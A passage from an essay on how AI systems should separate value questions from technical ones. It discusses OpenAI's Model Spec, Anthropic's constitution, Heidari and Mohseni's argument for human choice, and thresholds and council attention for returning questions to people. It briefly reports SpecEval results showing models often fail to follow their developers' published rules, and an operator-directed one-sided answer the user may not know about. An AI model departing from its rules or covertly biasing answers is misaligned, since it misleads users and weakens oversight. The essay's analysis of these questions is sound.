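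A model that sorts questions this way could easily miss the value choice in most of the ten cases. "What does a tonne of carbon dioxide cost society?" looks factual, so the model might look for the best-supported figure without mentioning the discount rate. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. That instruction would suit the carbon question better than the rule on factual questions does.

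Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can turn off the neutral default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does. OpenAI acknowledges that the person reading the answer may not know about the instruction. OpenAI doesn't allow outside companies to bias answers this way where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT.

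OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises and models' limits, and some unspecified small ones, but don't mention the rule on moral questions.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a similar default. Claude should give balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear, and should generally not volunteer opinions on subjects such as abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if that is unwelcome. Claude may decline to share a view while admitting that it has one, whereas one of OpenAI's example answers on affirmative action begins with the model saying it has no opinion.

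Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts based on their developers' published rules and used each developer's own models to judge the responses. Google's models complied 64 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Anthropic's 82 percent. Developers have since replaced those models, and some low scores came from judges that applied a rule too literally. For example, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule on emergencies called for a disclaimer and generic advice.

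### What if an AI knew our values perfectly?

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that people should choose which questions science pursues, even if an AI could correctly predict what they would choose. They argue that people form their values partly by deliberating, so a prediction would skip the process through which a community decides what it cares about. They compare this to an election, where even a forecast that was certain to be right couldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

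The comparison is convincing for public decisions but less so for private ones. A person can authorise a prediction in advance, for instance by letting an AI agent speak for them about resuscitation. Once they are unconscious, they can't deliberate, and an accurate prediction may be the best anyone can offer.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, and they see this as a reason to involve more people. But if that won't happen, the choice may be between an AI's prediction and an official's guess, and the prediction might serve people better.

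Even perfect knowledge of each person's values wouldn't settle what a group should do. Suppose three residents would accept 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000 hours of delay to prevent a serious injury, and the switching value for lowering a road's speed limit is 25,000 hours. Their average of 30,000 favours the lower limit, but two of the three would vote against it. An AI system with all three exact figures would still need a rule for combining them, and choosing that rule is a value question.

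In practice, people would also have to know that the system understood their values, and they can't confirm this just by asking it. Heidari and Mohseni argue that human judgement provides a check on a system's proposals that doesn't depend on the system itself.

### Who decides what counts as a value question?

Where to draw the line is itself largely a value question, so whoever draws it has already made a decision that the proposal reserves for people. That doesn't make every question on both sides of the line a matter of values. For example, where to set the voting age is a value question, but once a country has chosen 18, a clerk can check a birth certificate without making a political choice.

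The calculation that sets a standard of evidence for dioxin also works here. Suppose that wrongly settling a value question is nine times as bad as needlessly asking people about a technical one. An AI system should then return to people any question that has more than a 10 percent chance of depending on a disputed value. People will disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks it should be 4 would return questions above 20 percent, and someone who thinks it should be 19 would return those above 5 percent. But they disagree only about questions between 5 and 20 percent, so they can divide the rest between people and AI without agreeing on a ratio.

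Heidari and Mohseni concede that the boundary isn't sharp in science either, because a choice of method can depend on how serious an error would be. They would sometimes have researchers and the people affected decide together, instead of giving each group separate questions to decide.

The objection is a good reason not to let developers or their systems draw the line in private. Tucker likewise wants elected politicians to decide which distributive choices are too important for an independent agency. A developer or a government office could publish a list of the kinds of question its system settles without asking, and let people challenge any entry they think is a value question mistaken for a technical one.

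### Limited attention

People can answer only a limited number of the questions an AI returns to them. Suppose the city reviews 2,000 streets, and 300 of them have switching values between 10,000 and 60,000 hours. If the council spent ten minutes on each of the 300, it would need 50 hours, which would take time from its other work.

The council could choose a weight instead of deciding street by street. If it agreed that preventing a serious injury is worth between 25,000 and 35,000 hours of delay, the AI could settle every street whose switching value falls outside that range. If the 300 switching values are spread evenly, the council would have 60 streets left to decide, which would take 10 hours. This saves time because the same weight applies to every street. It would save much less time for a booking agent, whose user may care about different things on each trip.

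Heidari and Mohseni note that communities already save full deliberation for important decisions, as legislatures do, and delegate routine ones. They also worry that people will rubber-stamp an AI's proposals, since nobody can see whether a person really chose the one it ranked first. They propose that a named person answer for each choice, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal. A councillor who must explain in public why the limit on the ring road is worth eight hours of each driver's year is less likely to approve it unread. But these steps take time, so they make sense for the band of 25,000 to 35,000 hours and perhaps for the 60 streets, but not for all 2,000.

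A weight the council sets once can also stay in use after the reasons for it no longer hold, as the FDA's one-in-a-million figure did. The council could give the weight an expiry date, so that the AI has to bring the question back every few years even if nobody complains. The council would also have to decide whom to consult each time. A public meeting mostly attracts people who have free evenings and strong opinions about roads, while a random survey reaches more of the other residents but gives them less time to think.
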